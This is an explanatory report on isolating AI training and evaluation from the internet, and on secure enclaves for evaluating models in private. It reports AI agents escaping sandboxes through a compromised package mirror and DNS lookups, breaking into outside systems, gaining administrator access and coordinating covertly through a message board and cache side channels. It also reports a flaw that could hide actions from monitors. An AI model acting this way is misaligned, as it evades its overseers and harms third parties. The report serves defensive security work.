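2. It sends the block's address and key to the half of the job on the other node.
3. The other node's card uses the address and key to read or write the block. The data can go straight between the card and the GPU without passing through the host's main memory.

The kernel helps set up the transfer but doesn't handle the data, so the data bypasses packet filters in the kernel, including Sandman's outbound guard and most Kubernetes network policies. A network card that carries 400 gigabits a second could copy the 16-gigabyte model in about a third of a second, compared with seven weeks using the package names in the earlier example.

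The key in step 1 protects a block of memory from other machines that don't have the key. It doesn't stop a malicious job from sending its own data to an accomplice, because the job can give the accomplice a key.

The network cards and switches have to enforce the separation instead. InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, has *partitions* for this purpose. A central program called the subnet manager assigns each network port to its partitions. Every packet carries a partition number, and the receiving card discards packets from partitions it isn't in. Switches can make the same check. On Ethernet, an operator can get a similar result by using the switches to put ports in separate virtual networks. For the billing job, the cluster could create a partition with only the ports of her two nodes and remove it when the job ends.

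This is straightforward when each job has whole nodes. If two jobs share a node and a network card, a rule for the port applies to both. Many cards can act as several virtual cards, one for each job, but then the card has to apply separate rules to each virtual card.

An attacker who gained control of a host through the toolkit flaw could remove any network filter in its kernel and might be able to change the network card's settings. Rules in the switches would still apply, as would rules in a card that has its own processor and that only the operator can configure. The software for these cards also needs updates, and ADGM's alert includes a flaw in NVIDIA's Mellanox network software as well as the toolkit flaw.

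Finally, a training partition usually has to include more than the job's own nodes. If the storage servers use the same fast network, the job needs to reach them to load its model and save its checkpoints. Two jobs in separate partitions can then exchange data through a directory that both can access, even if the operator has configured the switches correctly.

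## OpenAI's research environment: from approved services to offline training

Two jobs with no network route between them can still exchange data through a server that both are allowed to use, and OpenAI's research clusters had such a server. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation reached the internet through the service that supplied their software packages. OpenAI redesigned its sandboxes in August. In September, another model reached the internet through DNS, and OpenAI now trains its most capable models on a stored copy of the web.

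### The container service before July 2026

OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes CaaS (container-as-a-service), which ran commands for models in training and evaluation. Each run had its own containers, where an agent could use a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer. OpenAI set the network rules for each workload separately from the containers. Some workloads had no internet or tools, while others could install packages or do limited browsing.

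Two shared services provided this access. One was a *package mirror*, an internal server that gets software packages from public registries and passes them on. OpenAI ran JFrog's Artifactory on its own systems for this, so containers didn't have to contact the public registries and installations were more reliable. The other, WebCache, gave some workloads web content under centrally enforced rules.

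Many workloads used the same credential for the mirror. A shared credential is easy to distribute to thousands of containers, but it doesn't identify which run is making a request, and an operator can't revoke it for one run without cutting off the rest. OpenAI had meant its network controls to show which model had done what, and a shared credential makes this harder.

This was a sensible design by ordinary standards. It resembled the billing researcher's allowlist, which gives her job no route to the internet but lets it use a package server that has one.

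### How the package mirror became a way out

In July 2026, agents under evaluation compromised the package mirror, reached the internet through it and entered the production systems of Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the mirror had its own internet access so that it could download packages. This is transitive access, as in the billing example, but with a worse outcome. The billing researcher's package server leaked data while working as intended, whereas a job that takes over a service can reach everything that the service's machine and credentials can reach, whatever the service was for.

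An operator can work out a sandbox's worst-case reach in three steps:

1. List every service the sandbox can contact.
2. Add every system that those services can contact or hold credentials for.
3. Repeat step 2 for the systems just added, until nothing new appears.

For some CaaS workloads, step 1 gives access to little more than the mirror, but step 2 already gives access to the public internet. A firewall rule on the sandbox affects only step 1.

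OpenAI's rule for direct connections worked in at least one case. On 9 July, an agent gained control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from it. The outbound controls blocked the attempt, but the agent then got out through the mirror.

The mirror also let agents in different sandboxes communicate. In May, agents began leaving files on it with requests for other agents, and these grew into a message board. The shared credential let them write to the mirror, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw. Installing a package normally requires only read access, so granting write access clearly departed from least privilege. After OpenAI rebuilt the mirror in early July, agents put their messages in directory names instead.

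Staff had seen parts of this earlier. In late May an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led responders to the board again, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use made the mirror unavailable, OpenAI took it offline and found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The company blocked the flaw they had used, removed the shared credential from new workloads and restarted cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI had repaired the mirror but left it between the sandboxes and the internet, and agents reached the internet again the next day through a different flaw. The company detected the wider activity on 19 July, and by then agents also had administrator access to one of its own research clusters.

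### Tasks that no model had solved

The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a task that a model had solved.

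Some of this difference may come from how long agents spent on each task. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to find and use the board, and an agent stuck on a task tends to use more of its budget. The unsolved tasks also weren't necessarily impossible, although the evaluation's creators had said that some might be. Even so, tasks without a reachable solution clearly put more strain on a sandbox than the others.

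Access limits can make a task impossible. On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, in a sandbox with no internet access, which OpenAI hadn't intended. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried, without success, to use the mirror to get outside the sandbox. Amazon's check for coding tasks, which requires a known correct solution to pass under the job's own network settings, would catch a task like this before training. For tasks with no known solution, where this check can't help, an operator could let agents report that they are stuck and end the attempt instead of continuing to search.

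Training made the problem worse because some attempts earned a reward after the agent had probed the infrastructure around it, which reinforced the probing. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over the course of one training run that contributed to the main model behind the incident.

### The August redesign

OpenAI's new design assumes that an attacker may take over any single workload, service or machine. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), such a compromise shouldn't by itself open a route to the internet or to other internal networks.

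| Part | Before July | August design |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written code | Containers for each run | Sandboxes based on virtual machines, for high-risk or untrusted code |
| Network limits | Rules that varied by workload | One layer at the sandbox and an independent one in the cluster |
| Supporting services | Shared mirror, often with a shared credential | Fewer shared services, with the rest isolated, restricted or replaced |
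| Web content | Web cache for some workloads | Cached content only for high-risk work, live fetching for other work case by case |

The strictest rules apply to cybersecurity work and to Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities. The events of 9 July showed that at least some of the old containers already ran inside a virtual machine, so the move to virtual machines was probably a smaller change than it looks in the table. The isolation requirement also covers software that reads a model's output. A grading program that opens a file from the model can be as exposed as the sandbox the file came from.

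The two network layers work in sequence. If a program in the billing researcher's sandbox tries to contact an outside address, a rule at the sandbox blocks the connection. A program that has escaped and taken over the host may be able to remove that rule, as with Sandman's outbound guard. The cluster's gateways and firewalls still block the connection, and the host has no permission to change them. OpenAI also tries to prevent workloads and compromised services from creating new outbound paths, because these could be used to get around the blocks.

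A second layer helps most when it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. Suppose each layer misses one escape attempt in 100. If their failures are unrelated, both miss one attempt in 10,000. But if a fifth of each layer's failures have a common cause, such as a single administrator account that controls both, at least one attempt in 500 gets past both. These figures are only an illustration, because attackers look for weaknesses instead of trying at random. Still, a shared account or configuration file can remove most of the second layer's benefit.

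OpenAI doesn't give a total cost for this work, but it mentions "great cost and delays" to its research. Right after the July incident, it paused its most capable models on research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the workloads one by one. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra's workloads still hadn't moved to the new environment.

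### The DNS gap of 20 September

About a month later, a research model found a route that the redesign had left open. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* describes the incident, based on a report by OpenAI's alignment team. The model had to identify the author of a blog post from clues, and its search tool returned nothing useful. It tried to reach search engines directly and failed. But the sandbox's DNS server forwarded lookups outside the sandbox, and the model used them to send questions to a public chatbot.

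OpenAI filtered DNS rather than blocking it entirely, as Sandman's outbound guard does, and the filter had a configuration error. Afterwards, the company added blocks at two independent layers and allowed lookups only for approved domains and record types. This suggests that the two network layers announced in August hadn't both covered DNS.

Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it soon afterwards. The system that should have stopped the run automatically didn't work. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the model kept running for another two and a half hours, until someone stopped it by hand.

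A name in a DNS lookup can hold up to 253 characters, enough for a short question. If an agent sent ten lookups a second with 100 bytes of data in each, it could send 9 megabytes in two and a half hours. That is far less than the weights of a large model but enough for many passwords. OpenAI now claims it can stop a model much faster. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes measures that the company published on 18 November. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and research systems can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. At the same rate, an agent could send 35 kilobytes in that time. The 35 seconds don't include the time before an alert or the time a person takes to decide.

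OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days and restarted on 1 October. It decided not to resume training the model that had used the gap.

### A stored copy of the web

On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the environment in which the company now trains these models. OpenAI's statement that day, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), says the September model had found a way out of this environment, so the company had already been using it for some time.

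OpenAI collects and indexes web pages in advance and keeps the copies inside the research environment. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents still have browsers, tools for operating a computer, and places to run code, but they work on the stored material and may communicate only with authorised agents. These restrictions apply to all training of the most capable models and to most evaluations.

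Much ordinary work can continue under this rule. An agent can search the index, follow links from one stored page to another and practise using simulated websites. It can't open a page that nobody stored or do anything that needs a live service, such as ordering a real product. OpenAI mainly wants to keep untested models from affecting other people's systems, and using copies of websites works well for this because an agent that breaks a copy harms nobody outside.

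Stored pages should also make training results more consistent. If a live page changes or goes down between a model's attempts at a task, some attempts fail for reasons unrelated to the model. A stored page is the same every time. The operator can also leave out pages that contain the answers, which is hardly possible on the live web.

The main weakness is gaps in the collection. If the page that identifies a blog's author isn't stored, the task can't be solved honestly, and a persistent agent may look for a way out of the environment, as in May and September. Before training, an operator can check that the stored pages are enough to solve each task. This takes more work than Amazon's check because a web search task has no reference patch to run.

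### The connections that remain

Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI removed many connections from its research environment after the July incident but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. The billing job needs the same kinds of services, because its researcher has to see whether training is going well and the cluster has to verify who submitted the job.

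These services are hard to make safe because they must accept input from the systems they serve. A logging service accepts whatever text a run writes, and some of that text may come from a model. If the service also sends data to an outside monitoring company, it connects the run to the internet, much as the package mirror did.

OpenAI tested these services with its own models, and the agents found flaws in "almost every one". The flaws gave the agents limited forms of internet access. OpenAI says it has since applied patches, tightened the network rules and informed the vendors.

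This result fits the lesson of July. The package mirror wasn't unusually weak, since a search with enough effort found flaws in nearly every comparable service. Operators are therefore safer removing a service, or its own outside connection, than relying on it to have no flaws.

### What OpenAI's own agents found

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* describes these tests, in which teams of agents attacked purpose-built copies of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The agents used some of OpenAI's most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra Cyber, which is specialised in cybersecurity. They tried to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate between sandboxes that should have been separate. In some tests, OpenAI assumed that the inner protections had already failed. It started an agent outside its sandbox,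 with full control of the host and no monitor, to see whether the outer layers would contain it.

OpenAI gave the agents source code, configuration details and documents about possible weaknesses. An agent in training would normally have to discover this for itself, so the tests favoured the attacker. The tests also used hundreds of billions of tokens. At an assumed $5 per million, 300 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million, which few other operators could spend on testing a sandbox.

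Some agents escaped from microVMs by combining several flaws. OpenAI therefore wanted the cluster's network layer not to depend on the sandbox, so that an escaped agent would still have to get past it.

Other agents passed information through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that virtual machines on the same host may share. To send each bit, one agent either pushed certain data out of the cache or left it there. The other timed its own reads and treated slow and fast reads as the two values of the bit. This created no network traffic between them, so a firewall could not have detected it. Researchers had demonstrated such a channel between two of Amazon's virtual machines in 2017, but here the agents built one themselves, including the code for their messages.

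The agents also communicated through the timing of writes to shared storage, through competition for processor time, and through a store of security certificates in the offline web system. These tests show what the agents could do when asked. In most of them, OpenAI had pointed the agents to the channel or given them a method, and most of the channels were slow and hard to use. Each channel also needs a cooperating agent at both ends, although the July incident showed that agents on separate tasks may cooperate.

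OpenAI responded by adding monitoring for attempts to coordinate, which can detect the use of a channel but doesn't close it. An operator can close the cache channel by giving each run its own physical machines, but that would leave much of the hardware idle because agents' sandboxes spend most of their time waiting for the model.

TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI contributed patches to the Linux kernel, gVisor, Kata Containers and Moby, the project behind Docker. Other operators that use this software, including Tencent and Reflection, also benefit. The agents found fewer flaws as the tests went on, which is some evidence that the defences had improved against these models. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that are unknown today.

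In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In October, OpenAI made large-scale attack tests part of the evidence for deciding whether such runs can continue.

### What people outside OpenAI have confirmed

Nearly everything known about the new design comes from OpenAI. Diario TI describes the October post as the company's own account, which has not had a full independent audit, and notes that public records of flaws and fixes support only part of it.

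OpenAI's agents can find serious flaws in common software. Their best-supported finding is a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression library. OpenAI reported that an attacker could run code on affected systems by sending them harmful compressed data. The Brotli project published corrected versions on 21 October, and Node.js, which includes the library, released updates the same day. Researchers at the security company Imperva then reproduced the attack on an official Node.js image.

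The evidence for virtual-machine escapes is more mixed. One public advisory in this work concerns Kata Containers, but the flaw gives an attacker control only inside the virtual machine and, as far as the Kata developers know, doesn't affect the host. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) of the security company Trail of Bits independently found that an ordinary virtual machine on his own computer didn't contain an OpenAI cyber model.

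Outsiders have the least evidence about how well the whole system works. In its statement of 23 October, OpenAI claims that its agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. This is narrower than a claim that no route existed. The agents did get limited internet access through the remaining services, so the claim depends heavily on the monitors.

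METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. According to Reuters, as cited by Diario TI, they reported on 22 October that they had found several new flaws, one of which would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

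| OpenAI's claim | Support from outside the company |
|---|---|
| Its agents found a serious flaw in Brotli | Strong: public fixes and a reproduced attack |
| Its agents escaped from microVMs | Partial: some public fixes, and Dinaburg's escape from a different virtual machine |
| Its agents found no easy route to the internet that they could hide | None so far, and an earlier review found a way to hide actions |
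| It fixed the flaws from that review in its production safeguards | Not verified as of 22 October |
| It can halt a model's output within 35 seconds | None so far |

An outside team could test the last of these claims fairly easily by giving the order at a random time and measuring the delay. It is much harder to test whether a hidden route remains, because the searchers may not be skilled enough to find it.

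### Evaluations with live internet by mistake

Other organisations had a simpler problem in 2026. Some of their evaluations were supposed to run offline, but the network was misconfigured. Anadolu Agency reported in July, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, that three of Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April.

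The same kind of mistake affected OpenAI's models at an outside company, Irregular. In its account of third-party cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI describes a test there in which the models had to find hidden information in a simulated network. The models were told they had no internet access, but the test environment let them reach the public internet. A model told it has no internet access has good reason to treat any machine it can reach as part of the exercise.

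OpenAI's agents in July had to get past a working limit, but the misconfigured evaluations had none, so virtual machines and extra kernels would have made no difference there. A probe like Sandman's, which tests network access before each run and stops the run if anything outside responds, would have helped and taken much less work. The probe should also try DNS lookups, since testing only ordinary connections would probably have missed the gap of 20 September.

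When a check fails, people still need to stop the run quickly. At the UK AI Security Institute, another outside evaluator of OpenAI's models, monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff stopped the evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detection.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has restricted live internet access for its newest models. InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) dates the start of Anthropic's restrictions to two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

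### The cost of disconnecting completely

After each incident, many people asked why OpenAI didn't disconnect its models from the internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the main objection in *Fortune*. Physically separating the data centres would in effect mean stationing research teams inside them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the extra security would justify this burden if only one company did it.

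An anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote on X in September that training draws on many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. The engineer said each of them can introduce new connections and mistakes, but still considered the problem solvable, according to Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

Adler's objection is convincing for whole data centres but much less so for sandboxes. Researchers need to connect to the cluster, but the code a model writes usually doesn't need internet access. Thomson's small team had already separated the two kinds of access for its code evaluations, and OpenAI's offline environment does something similar on a far larger scale. The separation is still incomplete because OpenAI needs outside connections for some monitoring and testing, and those connections share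 infrastructure with the sandboxes.

OpenAI no longer presents isolation as enough, and on 18 November it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. It combines sandboxes, virtual machines and network limits with training that discourages harmful behaviour and monitoring of what models do. Its own tests support this approach, having found ways through the virtual machines and nearly all the remaining services. But the training and monitoring are harder for an outsider to check. Anyone with access can test whether a sandbox can reach a given address, but no comparable test shows whether a model would try to get out in an unfamiliar situation.

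Adler's doubt about acting alone came up again on 30 November. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for standards that would apply to every developer. The first threshold it proposed depends on how reliably a developer can monitor a model's behaviour.

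## Outside evaluations in which neither side may copy the other's material

People outside a company such as OpenAI could check more of its claims if they could test its models themselves. An outside evaluator usually has two ways to do this, each with a serious drawback. She can send her questions to the developer's service, but then the developer can read them, and they may end up in its next model's training data. Or she can run the model on her own machines, but then the developer has to give her a copy of the weights.

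Developers rarely give outside evaluators their models' weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and adds that governments increasingly treat stolen weights as a security risk. In February 2023, Meta gave its model LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

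Evaluators also have good reason to keep their questions secret, because a model that has trained on a question may answer it correctly without having the ability being tested. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and others that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. The developer can promise not to store the questions, but the evaluator then has to trust the developer to keep that promise and make no mistakes.

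### What each level of access lets an evaluator test

A report from RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes three levels of access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, take the levels from earlier work by Charnock and others:

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers, refusals and basic documentation | Basic assurance and a search for vulnerabilities |
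| Grey-box | Also log-probabilities, the model's raw written reasoning, selected activations and fine-tuning | Better tests of what the model can do, and a more thorough search for vulnerabilities |
| White-box | Also the full weights, activations, gradients and training data | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk |

An evaluator testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon can question it through an ordinary query interface and count the refusals. A model that refuses may still be able to help, so with grey-box access she could fine-tune it to stop refusing and ask again. With white-box access, she could also look in its activations for signs that it detects that it is being tested.

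An outside evaluator can have white-box access without receiving a copy of the weights. She can work inside the developer's own environment, where she runs her programs on the weights but can't take files out. Hurel and colleagues recommend such "no-export environments", along with session logs, security screening and credentials that expire automatically. This arrangement allows the most thorough tests, but it puts her test questions on the developer's machines and probably in its logs.

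Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as high when evaluators can read a model's internals. They rate it as medium when evaluators can only send queries, because someone can still train an imitation on the answers. These ratings are the judgement of the experts they consulted, and Google funded the work. None of the three levels of access, by itself, hides the evaluators' questions from the developer.

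### Encrypted memory, attestation and keys

The virtual machines described so far protect the host from the code inside them, and *confidential computing* also protects that code and its data from the host. It uses processor features that create an *enclave*, a protected environment whose memory the machine's owner can't normally read. Intel's version for whole virtual machines is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

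An evaluation in an enclave goes roughly like this:

1. One party rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. The processor creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in main memory. The key stays in the hardware, so the host's administrator sees only scrambled data.
2. The software loads in layers, from the firmware through the operating system to the evaluation program. Each layer calculates a *hash*, or fingerprint, of the next one before starting it. Changing even one character of a program changes its fingerprint.
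3. The enclave creates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt data, but only the private key, which never leaves the enclave, can decrypt it.
4. Each party sends the enclave a random number. The processor signs a report that contains this number, the fingerprints and the public key. This is *attestation*. The signing key comes from secrets built into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old report as new.
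5. Each party compares the fingerprints with those of the software it has approved. If they match, the developer encrypts the weights and the evaluator encrypts her questions so that only this enclave can recover the keys to them. If they don't match, neither party sends anything.
6. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases the result in the agreed form. It then shuts down, and the processor destroys the memory key.

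A fingerprint is useful only if the parties know which program it belongs to. With a *reproducible build*, anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same program and therefore the same fingerprint. The lowest layers, such as the processor's built-in microcode, are closed source, so both parties have to trust Intel or AMD for those.

A large model also needs a GPU that supports confidential computing. NVIDIA's H100 was the first. It has its own attestation, and data passing between it and the CPU is encrypted. The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory, which is in the same package as the GPU chip, but it blocks the host from reading it.

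### The test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot of this method in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are secret. The evaluators were AVERI, a non-profit institute that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

According to Trask and colleagues, who include staff from most of the organisations involved, the test ran on a Google Cloud machine with Intel TDX and one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined, managed the submission and approval of code. AVERI used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before.

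AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the answers, and its staff judged the answers. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or answers.

Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method, not about Gemini's safety. It shows that two organisations were willing to put real secrets into an enclave. An earlier pilot by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) used the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as public stand-ins for such secrets.

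For AVERI, the weakest part of the arrangement was that the cloud provider was Google, the company it was hiding its test questions from. Cloud providers usually have little interest in a customer's test questions. Enclaves are meant to protect users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't work together against them. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Nothing suggests that Google abused its position. Another company's cloud would have protected the questions better, but Google would then have had to put its weights on that company's machines.

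### Why approved code can still leak

Attestation shows which software an enclave loaded, but not whether that software is harmless. If the evaluation program contains a line that sends every question to an outside address, the attestation report will still be correct, because it only identifies the program by its fingerprint. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote login, which would let an administrator change the code after the other party has received the report.

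Someone has to read the code before approving it. In the 2024 pilot described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues), a researcher first wrote the evaluation using a fake model and fake data. Both organisations then reviewed and signed all the code that would run.

This is harder when the code is secret too, as when a developer doesn't want to reveal how its model works or an evaluator doesn't want to reveal how she scores the answers. OpenMined's solution lets each side hide parts of its code while a checker confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an allowlist. The list can include a function that adds two tensors, but not one that opens a network connection. Like the checks on graphs of fixed operators, this excludes any code that needs a function that isn't on the list.

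Gemini's software used Google's own functions, and replacing them with open-source ones was too much work for the pilot, so AVERI couldn't inspect everything. Google told AVERI about this limit, and AVERI accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't fully reproduce the enclave's operating system, because building it requires private signing keys. Attestation could therefore confirm that the enclave had loaded particular software, but AVERI had to trust Google about part of what that software did.

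The model server exchanged data through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine, so it didn't need a network connection to answer prompts. Open code around a server like this can therefore block its network access entirely.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could contain a model that tries to change its own sandbox, because the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would halt at once. That doesn't follow from the attestation they describe, which measures software as it loads. Their remote-login example involves a change after loading. Detecting such a change would require other software that keeps checking while the model runs.

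Attestation also can't show that customers get the model that passed the test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes publishing the model's fingerprint and test result in a public log. The service customers later use would also run in an enclave, and would not start if its model had a different fingerprint. Customers would have to check the enclave's report themselves or trust someone to do it for them.

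### How much a result can carry

Even if the enclave has no other way to send data out, a dishonest program can hide information in the approved result. The form of the result limits how much. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions of about 100 bytes each:

| Approved result | Most it can carry | What could fit in it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of correct answers | 10 bits | two letters |
| Right or wrong for each question | 1,000 bits | three 39-byte passwords |
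| 1,000 written answers of up to 2,000 bytes | 2 megabytes | all the questions, 20 times over |

The number of correct answers on a 1,000-question test can take only 1,001 values, so it carries at most about 10 bits. The two parties should agree on how precisely to report a score, since a number with 15 decimal places can carry about 50 bits. They should also limit repeat runs, because 100 separate scores can carry as much information as a full list of which answers were right or wrong.

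The written answers could contain the questions if the developer receives them, or pieces of the model if the evaluator does. At 2 megabytes a run, though, copying the billing researcher's 16-gigabyte model would take 8,000 runs. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, similarly contrasts extracting a model through its query interface, which is slow, with copying it from memory, which gives a perfect copy. An enclave is meant to prevent copying from memory, and a small output makes extraction through queries even slower.

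Schnabl and colleagues release only one combined result from the enclave. Releasing one result works for multiple-choice questions, which a short program can mark. AVERI's staff had to read Gemini's answers to decide whether they were harmful, so free text had to leave the enclave. A second model inside the enclave could grade the answers and release only a score, but then nobody could read the answers to find grading mistakes.

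### The cost in money and time

Schnabl and colleagues measured the overhead of an enclave using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public model. They ran it in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. These enclaves had no GPU, so the researchers had to compress the model's weights to four bits each. They sent the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The last column gives the scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

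| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, no enclave, uncompressed weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

With the same number of cores, running in the enclave was only about 10% slower than running without it. It cost more than twice as much because it needed a larger machine, part of which is reserved for the host. By the prices Schnabl and colleagues list, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. They give the figure as 21.7, but that is the ratio for four cores without an enclave.

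The absolute cost is still small. If 1,000 answers average 100 tokens each, the test costs $5.80 instead of 12 cents. The wait is a bigger problem, at about 15 hours instead of eight minutes.

Enclaves with GPUs should be far faster. For both of its pilots, OpenMined cites NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% overhead for the H100 but reports no measurement of its own. Schnabl and colleagues, however, expected a finished GPU version to have an overhead of perhaps five times.

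The human steps in these evaluations may take longer than the computation. The 2024 evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to agree on and run with everyone on the same call, but only 71 seconds of that went to moving the data, running the test and returning the result. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle. NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards. Those standards could shorten the process.

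For now, the method suits a fixed set of questions better than open-ended investigation. An approved program can accept new prompts while it runs, but if an evaluator sees something odd and wants to examine the model's activations, both sides would need to approve new code.

### Attacks that enclaves don't stop

The host can't read an enclave's memory directly, but it still controls much of the machine. Schnabl and colleagues mention three kinds of attack that researchers have demonstrated:

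- Side channels. On some AMD processors, the same data at the same address always produced the same scrambled value, so the host could tell when a value repeated.
- Interference. The host can interrupt the enclave at chosen moments and make a program inside it behave incorrectly.
- False memory addresses. A tampered memory module can make two addresses refer to the same place, which lets the host get around some of the processor's checks.

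Manufacturers can fix some of these flaws with new firmware. The attestation report covers the firmware version, so each party can refuse to send its data to a machine running an old version.

Physical attacks are harder to fix. Intel and AMD say their enclaves aren't designed to stop someone who fits equipment between the processor and its memory. AMD also leaves the software inside the enclave to deal with some side channels, such as those through the processor's cache. Schnabl and colleagues, however, claim that their design keeps out physical attackers. If an attacker extracted a chip's signing key, they could produce a valid report for a machine with no protection, and both parties would send their secrets to it.

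The parties need to consider who has physical access to the machine. A data centre that neither of them owns is safer than one that either owns, provided they both trust its staff.

Larger models will also need more machines. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would fill at least 13 GPUs of the kind used in the Gemini pilot. Trask and colleagues plan to connect such machines with encrypted links. Encryption hides the content of the messages between GPUs but not their timing, and *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* warns that the timing could reveal how a secret model works.

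## The SL5 standard and RAND's design: limiting what may run beside model weights

A state's intelligence service could carry out the physical attacks that Intel's and AMD's enclaves aren't designed to stop. Security Level 5 (SL5) is a proposed level of protection for AI systems, meant to withstand such attackers. In 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security specialists, published a draft standard for companies that are still developing models, and RAND, a US research organisation, published an SL5 design for data centres that only run finished ones.

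### From five security levels to a draft standard

The levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, RAND's researchers listed 38 kinds of attack, estimated how feasible each one was, and defined five security levels. Lisa Thiergart, who leads the task force, said in a talk that level 1 can stop amateurs at most, level 3 is meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, and level 5 is meant for a company that a state has made a priority target. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, guessed that most leading developers were then finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3.

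*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares a level 5 attack to the work of 1,000 experts over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over decades. The standard aims for security that "could plausibly thwart" such an attack, which is less than a guarantee.

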